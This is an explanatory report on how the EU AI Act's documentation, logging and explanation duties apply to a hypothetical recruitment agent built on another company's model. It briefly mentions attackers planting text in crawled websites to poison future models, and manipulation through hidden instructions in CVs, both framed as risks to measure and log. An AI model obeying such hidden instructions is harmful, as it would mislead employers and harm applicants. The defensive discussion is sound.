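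To grade the summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 questions. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplied by a weight for importance. The scores are combined into one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it). The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the grading. In early December 2026, its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that the lab thinks are missing a summary.

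| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ to C | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+ to D | C to F | 1 |

Most large providers now publish something, but coverage has not clearly improved since enforcement began. In August, the lab had found 39 of the 59 summaries it expected, or 66%. By December, the figure was 63%. Some of the summaries it has found since then are for old models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, which don't need one until August 2027.

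*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes what the summaries leave out. Although the template asks for crawled domains, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Publishers need a crawler's name to tell it to stay away, so this omission makes it harder to opt out. Other summaries used phrases such as "may use", which leave readers unsure whether the company took a given step.

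A low grade doesn't prove a breach. The method counts optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that go beyond the minimum, and the worst grade went to Phi-4, a 2024 model whose summary isn't due yet. Every section of the template also has equal weight, so the 14 questions on user data together count as much as the 46 on crawled data. A provider that trained only on licensed data has little to disclose and can score well with a short document, as Bria AI did. The second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of grading independently, so their lack of disagreement is weak evidence that the grades are reliable.

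Leaving out the crawled domains is harder to defend, because the template explicitly calls for them. A missing summary would be a clear breach if the model needed its own. The lab calls its list preliminary. A summary for one model can also cover another derived from it. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need a separate one if it is a modified version of Luna.

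### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' public disclosure on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average was 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

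Part of the fall comes from changes in the 2025 edition, which revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The seven companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the six whose reports the researchers compiled, so the index partly measures willingness to take part. Some disclosures did get worse, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and Annex XI requires both in the confidential file.

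The index can't show who complies with Article 53. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) lists the models scored, most of which came out before August 2025. Documentation for those models, which include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, isn't due until August 2027. A company with a score as low as 14 may also have a complete Annex XI file that only the AI Office can ask to see. A high score doesn't guarantee compliance either. IBM and Writer are two of the three highest scorers, but the AI Accountability Lab found no training-content summary for four newer IBM models or for two from Writer.

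Signatories of the 2025 code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. The code may not have caused the difference, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

### The case for secrecy

If two model makers can rent similar hardware and read the same research, their choice and mixture of training data may be their main competitive advantage. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Companies have also resisted disclosure under California's training data law. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures under that law were general and left out details that companies consider competitively sensitive, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data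 Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

Publishing detailed documentation could also help attackers. A list of crawled websites could show them where to plant text that would end up in the next model, and detailed safety test results could reveal which safeguards are weak.

Another reason, which companies have less incentive to publicize, is the risk of lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it examined in August mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

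None of this justifies not writing the Annex XI file. The file goes only to authorities, which must keep it confidential under Article 78. The trade-secret argument is relevant to what customers and the public receive, and the template already allows for it by requiring less detail about licensed data. Withholding a crawler's name is especially hard to justify, because a crawler that identifies itself accurately sends its name to every website it visits. The full list of domains is more sensitive, and a provider could reasonably argue that disclosing it helps competitors and attackers.

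*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, gives the usual reply to the companies, which is that well-funded labs should be able to comply since small teams do. This answers complaints about workload but not about secrecy, because an open research project such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus has fewer commercial secrets to protect. IBM is a better counterexample because it sells models to businesses and still discloses far more than its competitors. It may have less to lose, though, since it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

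*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares data transparency policies to nutrition labels for food and argues that they often miss their aims because they take too little account of research on effective disclosure. In the recruitment case, the software firm could not learn from even a complete list of websites whether the model undervalues applicants with career breaks. Test results would be much more useful, but Annex XII doesn't list them.

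### What the software firm has to write

Article 11 requires the software firm to draw up technical documentation before it sells the agent, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, though small companies may use a simplified form. If the agent is built on another company's model, the firm will have only some of the required information.

| Annex IV item | What the firm has | What it may lack |
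|---|---|---|
| Use of pre-trained systems | The model's name and how the agent calls it | The exact version behind the interface |
| General logic and design choices | Standing instructions, scoring rules, tools | How the model weighs the words in a CV |
| Training data | Its own fine-tuning data and reference documents | The model's training data beyond the summary and the Annex XII information |
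| Accuracy for particular groups | Results of its own tests | Applicants' ethnicity, disability and other traits that CVs rarely state |
| Planned changes | Its own update schedule | The model maker's plans |
| Cybersecurity | Permissions and access controls for the agent | Weaknesses the model maker has found but not disclosed |

The model maker can't supply everything in the last column either. Nobody can fully state how a large language model weighs a phrase in a CV, because the weighting emerges from billions of numbers set during training. The firm can document what it told the model to look for and measure how scores change when it alters the CV. An authority can probably expect no more than this description of the model's behaviour.

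Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that a company building on someone else's model can rely on the maker's training-content summary and need only document the layers it controls, such as fine-tuning data and the documents the system searches. This is sensible, since Annex IV requires documentation of training data only "where relevant". But the company is still responsible for results. If training data it has never seen makes the agent rank women lower, the company has to find that out and deal with it.

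Companies also have documentation gaps in the layers they do control. Paul and Nandy examined a high-risk advisory chatbot that its developer had fine-tuned on 42,000 question-and-answer pairs written by experts. The training-content summary for the underlying model was available, but the developer could name the source of only 67% of its own pairs. The rest came from a contractor with no documented quality process, so better information from the model maker would not have filled the gap.

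### Why one accuracy figure is hard to state

Annex IV and Article 13 both require the software firm to state how accurate the agent is, overall and, where appropriate, for particular groups. For a program that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture", accuracy is the share it sorts correctly. A recruitment agent scores candidates, summarises CVs, answers questions and writes letters, and each task needs its own definition of accuracy.

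The firm could score the agent by comparing its shortlist with a human recruiter's. If the agent agrees with one recruiter on 78% of applications and with another on 70%, it has no single accuracy score, and it could raise either figure by copying that recruiter's prejudices. Later job performance would be a better measure, but the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

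The summaries have a clearer standard, because a checker can compare every claim with the CV, but the result still depends on what the firm counts. If 98% of claims are correct, errors occur independently, and a summary contains 12 claims, only about 78% of summaries (0.98¹²) are free of errors. The firm could advertise 98% and a critic could cite 78%, and both would be correct. Neither figure measures omissions, such as a summary leaving out the applicant's most relevant job.

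Measurement adds further uncertainty. Checking thousands of summaries by hand is expensive, so companies often use another language model to judge them. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the order of the answers shifted such judges' preferences by 5 to 15 percentage points. Even a fixed formula such as BLEU, which scores a text by its overlap with a reference text, gives different results depending on how the software splits words.

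LLM-FACETS is an open-source tool that lets compliance staff run 18 such measures in a browser, without programming. It can also show where several judges disagree. Lucas and colleagues checked its calculations against established software. This shows that the tool computes the measures correctly, but not that a good score means a good summary. It is most useful to a software firm that wants its legal staff to see what a score is based on.

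The firm can't easily use a figure from elsewhere either. Chaturvedi and colleagues sorted language models' unsupported statements into five types but could not say how common each is, because the studies of such errors used incompatible definitions, prompts and fields. The model maker's benchmark results are also unreliable if the training data included the test questions, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed such overlap.

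A figure in the documentation can also go out of date without any change to the model. The advisory chatbot searched a collection of 84,000 documents, which its developer rebuilt every week. After three rebuilds in six weeks, the chatbot's rate of invented facts on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise this large, but nobody had updated the documentation.

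A harmonised standard could at least specify what companies should measure and how. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft on accuracy and robustness had not reached public consultation in early 2026. Until such a standard exists, the most honest option is to give several figures, each with its definition, test data, date and margin of error. A firm that gives only one percentage would find it hard to defend if an authority asked what it meant.

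### Automated checks on the documentation

Paul and Nandy want companies to turn vague requirements into numbers that software can check. They identify seven places where Articles 8 to 15 fit generative AI badly:

- the same input can give different outputs;
- the origin of training data is hard to trace;
- updates change behaviour without triggering a new assessment;
- agents can act faster than people can supervise them;
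- open-ended output has no obvious measure of robustness;
- new abilities can appear after the risk assessment;
- bias can lie in tone and wording.

Their framework addresses these with 43 pass-or-fail checks, some before each release and others while the system is running. Each check produces a record linked to an article of the Act.

For robustness, a company declares the level it claims in its documentation, the largest drop it will tolerate, and a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. The system must then reach

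required level = max(minimum, claimed level − tolerated drop)

If the company claims in the recruitment agent's file that the agent resists 95% of attempts to manipulate it through hidden text in CVs, and the tolerated drop is 3 points, the agent has to resist at least 92%. This is above the 90% minimum, so the 92% threshold applies. The company chooses most of these numbers, which is a weakness, because it could make the test easier to pass by claiming 90% instead of 95%. But the choice would be on record, so an authority could challenge it.

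The bias check repeats a request with one detail about the person changed, then compares the answers on eight features, such as how cautious they are or how strongly they recommend something. With 500 queries, the advisory chatbot's answers differed significantly on three of the eight. A software firm could adapt this check to recruitment by submitting the same CV under different names.

Paul and Nandy compared their checks with manual expert audits of two systems, the chatbot and a generator of marketing text. The checks found all eight problems the experts had identified in the chatbot and all four in the generator. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours, compared with 72 for the manual audit, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures that the software had flagged. Paul and Nandy don't compare the hours for the generator.

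Two systems are too few to show how often the checks miss a fault or raise a false alarm. The legal results also need some correction. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so the chatbot's problems are gaps in preparation, not breaches. The marketing generator isn't high-risk, and three of its four problems concern Articles 10, 11 and 15, which don't bind it. The fourth, the missing mark on its output, falls under a duty that does apply to it.

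Documentation can also pass a check without being useful. The check for the underlying model tests whether a training-content summary exists and is machine-readable. A summary graded D+ for usefulness could pass, and the software firm would know no more about its model than before.

### What reaches the employer

Under Article 13, the employer receives instructions for use, not the Annex IV file. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible. They must cover the agent's purpose, its accuracy and the tests used to measure it, known risks, human oversight, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect the logs. If the agent can provide information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that capability. Article 13 doesn't expressly require them to name the underlying model.

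Much of the detail is lost before the documentation reaches the employer. The model maker may know that its model performs worse in Polish than in English, but Annex XII doesn't expressly require it to pass on the test results. The software firm may have tested the agent only on English CVs. The employer then reads "94% agreement with expert recruiters" and uses the agent on applications written in Polish. This can happen without anyone lying or withholding a document that the Act expressly requires. Article 13 does require the instructions to mention known circumstances that may affect accuracy, but the software firm can't report a weakness it doesn't know about.

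There is no survey of the manuals that employers receive. The nearest evidence is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents from public sources up to the end of 2025. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and impact, 135 were empty. The empty share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results of the developer's own safety tests. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than just the model.

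The index shows that an employer comparing general business agents before buying can learn little about their safety from public sources. A developer with an empty entry may still have run tests or given information to its customers. The researchers did not test the agents or read confidential contracts, and only four developers sent substantive comments on the draft entries. The index also excluded agents built for a single field, so a dedicated recruitment agent would not have qualified.

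According to the index, platforms that let customers configure their own agents can't foresee every use, and those customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, selects the model automatically. An employer that sets up a recruitment agent with it would have to rely on HubSpot for information about the model, while HubSpot would need the employer to tell it about the vacancies and applicants.

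Nine of the 30 products let customers choose between models from different companies. A vendor that offers this choice for recruitment would need to test each model and state its accuracy separately, or limit the choice to the models it has tested. Otherwise, the accuracy figure in the employer's manual could describe a model that the employer isn't using.

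## Logs and the reconstruction of what a system did

Instructions for use describe how a recruitment agent is supposed to work, but finding out what it did with a particular job application requires its logs.

Article 12 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the recorded events must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider after release and by the deployer during operation. How much a provider must be able to trace depends on the system's intended purpose. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and has no such list for recruitment agents. Logs for remote biometric identification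 must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* gives the same six-month minimum for deployers, whose duty to keep logs is in Article 26(6). When the European Union (2026) amended the Act, it left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) unchanged, but it allowed the Commission to limit Articles 12 and 19 for AI in some Annex I products if the law on those products already gives equivalent protection.

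If the software firm hosts the recruitment agent, it controls the record of model calls and tool calls, while the employer controls its own HR database and mail server. If the employer runs the agent on its own machines, it controls most of the logs. The model maker is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent, so neither retention duty applies to any records it holds.

### Logs, traces, audit trails and explanations

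People often use these four words loosely, but they refer to different things:

- A log is a collection of entries about events, such as "14:03:07, model call, completed".
- A trace links the entries from one run, usually through a shared number, so that an investigator can follow one application from the CV to the letter.
- An audit trail is a record that an independent person can use as evidence. It has to be complete and protected against alteration.
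- An explanation gives the reasons for a result in terms that the affected person can understand.

A complete audit trail may not explain why a model produced a particular output. For example, the trail might show that a firm rejected an applicant who scored 61 because the cut-off was 65, without showing why the model gave that score.

The draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines traceability under Article 12 fairly narrowly. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Because this tests the system as a whole, a software firm could pass and still be unable to reconstruct an individual decision, such as a rejection. The definition could still change, and Article 12 also requires identifying risks to fundamental rights, which is arguably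 impossible without looking at individual cases.

### One application in thirty entries

The table shows what the recruitment agent's log might contain for the employer's 400 applications. All the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that every run has the same steps.

| Stage | Model calls | Tool calls | Documents retrieved | Human clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the CV | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
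| Answering three questions in the chat | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Scoring | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Drafting the letter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recruiter's review and sending | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **One applicant** | **7** | **8** | **12** | **3** |
| **400 applicants** | **2,800** | **3,200** | **4,800** | **1,200** |

One applicant's run produces 30 log entries, and the whole vacancy produces 12,000. The logs are easy to store. If each model call involves 25 kilobytes of text, all 2,800 calls fit into 70 megabytes. But an investigator who spent ten seconds on each entry would need 33 hours to read them all. If every entry had a run number, the investigator could pull up one applicant's entries and read them in five minutes.

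Applicant 217's two-page CV shows eight years of relevant experience, but the agent's summary lists three. The score is 61, and a recruiter confirms the rejection. The PDF reader may have lost a page, the model may have misread the dates, or a stored note on an earlier hire may have lowered the score. The employer may have raised the cut-off that morning. Each cause would point to a different company or person. The next table lists the fields an investigator needs to tell these causes apart.

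| Field | Question it answers | Entry for applicant 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and run number | Which events belong together, and in what order? | Run 217, 14:03:07 |
| Model version | Which model produced the result? | The exact dated version |
| Prompt and settings | What did the agent ask the model to do? | Standing instructions and "summarise work experience" |
| Retrieved data | What else did the model receive? | Job description, scoring guide, two notes on earlier hires |
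| Tool arguments | What exactly did the agent request from the tool? | PDF reader, page 1 only |
| Result | What came back? | Text of page 1; later, a score of 61 |
| Agent's identity and authority | Which agent acted, for whom and with what permission? | Screening agent, for the employer; may send letters only after approval |
| Human decision | Who accepted or changed the result, and when? | Recruiter B confirmed the rejection four seconds after opening the file |

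The tool arguments show that the agent requested only the first page of the CV from the PDF reader. The model then summarised that page correctly. An investigator who had only the CV and the score would probably have blamed the model. The software firm can also search the other 399 runs for the same argument and find every other applicant whose second page the agent did not read, which helps those applicants more than any explanation of this one case.

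The identity field matters most when an agent works through a person's account. If the recruitment agent sends letters with recruiter B's login, the mail server records that recruiter B sent them, and nobody can later tell the agent's actions from the recruiter's.

The firm doesn't need to copy every retrieved document into the log. Paul and Nandy suggest identifying each version of a document collection by a content hash, a short code that software calculates from the content and that changes if the content does. The firm keeps one copy of each version, and the log entry points to it. They also want the log to contain enough of each request's context to reconstruct what the model received.

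Some causes of a system's behaviour arise during training, before the run under review. The appliedAI Institute matches engineering records to the purposes in Article 12. A log of the system's inputs and outputs helps to find the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to detect drift. Records of training runs and dataset versions let an engineer trace a fault back to the data. A software firm that fine-tuned its model on HR text would need both kinds of record. With only the input and output log, it could establish that a particular version scored career breaks too harshly, but not which training examples had caused this.

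### What logs contain today

An agent can't run without some record, because its software has to send the model the earlier messages and tool results at every step. But this history often exists only in memory and disappears when the run ends unless the developer stores it. The interface of a hosted model usually returns the reply, a model name and a token count, and it is up to the customer to save them.

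Where developers do keep logs, these typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. That is most of the table above, except for the agent's authority and the human decision. The paper argues that such logs don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes also recording:

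- when authority passes between the person and the system;
- whether the system's actual role matches its declared one;
- each point at which someone was supposed to check the result;
- attempts to correct a misunderstanding;
- signs of whether an answer had support in the source material;
- who owned the final decision.

These fields are useful, but the legal argument is open to challenge. Article 12 expressly requires a record of who verified the results only for remote biometric identification systems. A software firm could reasonably conclude that the legislators deliberately left this requirement out for other systems. The paper's best reply is that Article 12(2)(c) requires logs to support the deployer's monitoring of how an agent operates, and the deployer can't do that if the log stops at the agent's recommendation. For applicant 217, the employer would probably learn most from the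 four seconds between opening the file and confirming the rejection, which a log of model and tool calls alone would not contain.

Chaturvedi and colleagues are more pessimistic about practice, writing that organisations using language models routinely lack a traceable record of how the system produced an output. They don't say how often this happens, and their review found that most accountability mechanisms in the literature had been argued for rather than measured. The interaction-trace paper also relies on illustrations, a synthetic hiring workflow and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice on refunds. There is therefore little evidence of how often an ordinary log is good enough to attribute an error.

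To test its agent's logs, a software firm could plant a known fault in each of 100 test runs, for example by dropping a page or inserting a misleading note, and give the logs to someone who doesn't know where the faults are. The share of faults this person locates would measure how good the logs are. Repeating the test with one log field removed would show whether that field is worth keeping.

### What the log can't recover

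**The model changes without notice.** Suppose the software firm requests the model by its product name, and the model maker installs a new version after the 180th application. Applicants 150 and 217 have nearly identical CVs, but one scores 67 and the other 61. Both log entries show the same model name. The firm can't tell whether the new version, the missing page or chance explains the difference, and it can't rerun the first application because the old version no longer exists. Replacing the model may also be a substantial modification, which the logs are meant to help identify under Article 12. Requesting a fixed, dated version solves most of this problem until the model maker retires that version.

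A model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Some interfaces let customers fix the random seed, but this doesn't always guarantee identical replies. Paul and Nandy point out that the input may also differ if the system searches for documents at the moment of the request. A rerun is therefore a new event and can't replace the original record, but it can still be informative. Suppose applicant 88 scored 64, one point below the cut-off, and the firm repeats the scoring 20 times with the saved prompt and documents. The applicant passes in six of them, so the rejection was partly luck, and the applicant's real chance of passing was somewhere between about 15% and 52%. Without the saved prompt and documents, the firm could not have run this check properly.

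Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but some makers return only a summary of it or nothing. The firm's log then contains the prompt and the score without the full reasoning between them. That reasoning might not reflect what determined the score, but it could show that the model had detected the missing page. A software firm could use its written agreement with the model maker under Article 25(4) to ask for version identifiers and notice of changes. The raw reasoning would be harder to get, because the article bases suppliers' obligations on the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a maker could reply that its competitors don't provide theirs either.

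When a recruitment agent consults another company's agent, each company holds only part of the record. Suppose the recruitment agent asks a second vendor's agent to check a degree and is told "not confirmed". The software firm has the question and the answer, but only the second vendor knows which register its agent searched and whether it misspelled the applicant's name. If that agent isn't high-risk, Article 19 doesn't oblige its provider to keep logs, and the record may be gone before the applicant complains. Ordinary software also holds some of the evidence. Nannini and colleagues list an applicant tracking system, a calendar, e-mail and an internal HR database among the outside systems that recruitment agents typically use. If these systems' clocks differ by a few seconds, an investigator may wrongly conclude that the recruiter approved a letter after it was sent. The software firm can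 reduce the problem by sending its run number with every request and asking the other companies to record it, but this only works with companies it has an agreement with.

### The draft standard on logging

ISO/IEC 24970 is the planned international standard on AI system logging, published in draft as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). National standards bodies voted on the draft until February 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who also co-wrote the paper by Nannini and colleagues, reports in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. The German standards body DIN lists it as a project, not a published standard, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

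The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical groundwork, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. Smith explains that the European standards include the annex that maps their clauses to the Act and makes a presumption of conformity possible. A software firm that follows only ISO/IEC 24970 would therefore probably not get that presumption. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and its listed publication date is 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps to this date, providers will have about six months to build what the standard requires before the duty starts in December 2027.

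The international draft treats risk as the main reason for logging anything. The provider decides which events matter on the basis of its risk management, and the technical documentation must justify the choice. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, groups the triggers for a log entry into three kinds:

| Kind of trigger | Examples in the draft | In the recruitment case |
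|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual input, user requests and their outcomes | The PDF reader fails; an applicant asks a question |
| Automated monitoring | Attacks, unwanted bias, input outside the intended field, model drift | Shortlisting rates for women fall; a CV contains hidden instructions |
| Human oversight | Interventions and audits | A recruiter overrides a score |

A log entry typically has a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. When something fails, the log should also include the error message, any retries, and whether the system alerted a user or passed the problem to a person. The provider must document what happens when the log's memory is full. This is easy to overlook, and an overloaded system may stop recording without warning.

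Applicant 217's case shows a weakness in logs built around errors. The PDF reader returned the requested page and the model summarised it. Nothing failed, so an error log would have no entry for this run. The trigger for user requests and their outcomes could capture it, depending on how much detail the provider decides to record.

The draft also doesn't settle whether an agent's log must contain every tool call. It lists communication between a system and its components as a possible source of log entries. Links between entries are mandatory only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A firm that leaves out tool arguments could argue that it saw no risk in them, but it would have to write down that reasoning, which would look poor after a case like applicant 217's.

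This flexibility is sensible because, as the draft's introduction acknowledges, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The European draft also has a clause on continually reassessing what to log. But the flexibility makes it difficult for an authority to show that a log is inadequate. Paul and Nandy turned much of the Act into pass-or-fail checks, but they left to future work the question of how detailed the logs of non-deterministic systems should be.

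### Making alterations visible

Article 12 doesn't mention protecting logs against alteration, although a provider under investigation has a motive to alter them. The international draft requires organisations to identify what they need to protect the integrity of their logs, and it lists checks for tampering as a possible part of a logging process. Paul and Nandy's seven checks on logging include tamper-evidence, retention, links between entries through a request number, and the ability to export the records.

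A common technique is a hash chain. The software calculates a code for each entry from its content and the previous entry's code:

code of entry *n* = hash(content of entry *n*, code of entry *n* − 1)

If the software firm later changes "page 1 only" in one entry, that entry's code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. The firm could hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, so it also has to send the latest code to an outsider, such as the employer or a timestamping service, at the end of each day. Anyone with the outsider's copy can then detect changes to entries made before that code was sent.

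Lodging the code protects entries only from that point on. A firm can still record false information, leave out an event, or edit the day's entries before the code is lodged in the evening. This is harder if the employer's systems independently record some of the same events, because the two records then have to match.

### Full records or data minimisation

The recruitment agent's log is full of personal data. If each of the seven model calls per applicant includes the CV, the log contains 2,800 copies of CVs from 400 people, almost all of whom the employer will reject. Some CVs mention illnesses, religion or family circumstances. The log also shows how fast each recruiter works.

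The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, limits organisations to the personal data necessary for a purpose and requires them to delete the data when it is no longer necessary. Under the amended Article 2(7), the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from specific exceptions such as the one for bias testing, so a provider has to satisfy both laws.

People who want full records argue that harm can take a long time to discover. Applicant 217 might complain within a week, but an applicant rejected because the agent undervalues career breaks has no reason to suspect it until someone compares results across many vacancies, which could take two years. By then, a log kept for six months is gone, along with the evidence for any claim. For irreversible harm, the CEN draft of May 2026 requires the provider to keep the logs until the harm can be identified and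 attributed. It is debatable whether losing a job to another candidate is irreversible, since money can compensate the applicant but the job has been filled.

The argument for shorter retention is that every copy of a log puts applicants at risk without benefiting them. Someone who stole the log would have 400 CVs and their scores. The firm might also be tempted to train its next model on old logs, although the applicants never provided their data for that purpose. VDE interprets the international draft as favouring deletion, with organisations keeping only the logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes for the long term.

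The Act seems to resolve the conflict for the first six months, because the GDPR allows organisations to process data when a legal obligation requires it. The GDPR sets no fixed deletion period for logs, so it is hard to see how it would "provide otherwise" and shorten the minimum in Article 19. The same reasoning helps if the employer cancels its contract in the third month. A company that processes data on a customer's behalf must normally delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU law requires it to store them.

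The argument is weaker after six months. Article 19 requires a longer period only if it is "appropriate to the intended purpose". A voluntary standard could be evidence of what is appropriate, but it can't create a legal obligation by itself. The obligation also covers only what Article 12 requires, and nobody has settled whether that includes full prompts. A firm therefore can't assume that the obligation justifies keeping all 2,800 copies, and a pointer to one stored CV would serve the same purpose.

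The two positions differ in principle, but a firm can narrow the gap in practice by keeping different parts of the log for different lengths of time. The software firm could keep everything for six months, then delete the CVs, chats and letters, and keep the model version, tool arguments, scores and decisions under a random number for, say, three years. If someone complained, it would exempt that person's run from deletion. If five of the 400 applicants complained, the firm would keep 150 full entries out of 12,000.

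This arrangement also works with a hash chain if the firm plans for it. For each CV, the chain can contain a code calculated from the CV and a random value that the firm stores with it. When the firm deletes the CV and the random value, the chain stays intact, and nobody can use the remaining code to test whether a particular person's CV was in the log.

The arrangement fails in the case that advocates of long retention care about most. Suppose that after 18 months the firm suspects its agent of marking down disabled applicants. The remaining records contain scores but no longer show who was disabled or what their CVs said. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be effective. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period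 has ended. This would be hard to read as permission to keep everyone's health information in case a suspicion arises later.

The firm would do better to test for bias while it still has the full records and to save the results. If it has kept the model version and the standing instructions, it can also run invented CVs through the old agent, with and without a mention of disability. That could show that the agent discriminated, but not which rejected applicants would otherwise have been shortlisted, because the evidence about them is lost.

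## Explaining decisions to the people they affect

A complete log can show the software firm why applicant 217 scored 61, but the AI Act doesn't entitle the applicant to see it. The Act instead gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the employer, which people often confuse with two other duties. The three provisions are:

- Article 26(11): the employer must inform applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them. All 400 applicants must get this notice, whatever the outcome and without having to ask.
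- Article 13: the software firm must design the agent so that the employer can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Applicants get nothing under this article.
- Article 86: a person who considers that a decision has harmed them can obtain an explanation of it from the employer.

Article 26(11) requires a notice that a machine scores applications, separate from the chat window's notice that a machine answers questions. Applicants must receive it even if they never open the chat. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* states this duty in one sentence, which doesn't specify when the notice must arrive or whether it must mention the right to an explanation. Existing staff get slightly more, because Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform them and their representatives before it starts using such a system at the workplace.

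Interpretability concerns whether the recruiter can make sense of the system's output. Lucas and colleagues write that transparency is always "for someone", and cite research showing that most explanation tools cover how a model works, while users want to know whether to trust a particular output. A recruiter who reads in the instructions for use that repeated scores vary by a few points might be able to use a score of 61 sensibly, but the same information wouldn't tell an applicant why the score wasn't higher.

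The notice and interpretability duties start in December 2027. If a court applied Article 86 from its formal start date of August 2026, applicants could demand an explanation of the AI system's role before Article 26(11) required employers to disclose that they had used the system.

### What Article 86 requires

According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if:

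- a deployer took the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output;
- the system's use appears in Annex III, other than in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly;
- the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no exception in EU or national law applies, and no other EU law already provides the right.

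A rejected job applicant should normally meet these conditions. The fourth depends on what the applicant thinks, so an employer can't refuse to explain the rejection just because it considers the decision fair. People harmed by AI in an Annex I product, such as a lift, have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Article 86 sets no deadline or form for the explanation. When the European Union amended the Act, it added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but not Article 86. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC had asked for guidelines on Article 86. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one.

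### The right that already exists in data protection law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a small contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as financially unreliable. The company that produced the assessment refused to explain it, partly citing trade secrets. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gave her a right to have the company explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data.

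The Court also said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because the person concerned could not understand it. It could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

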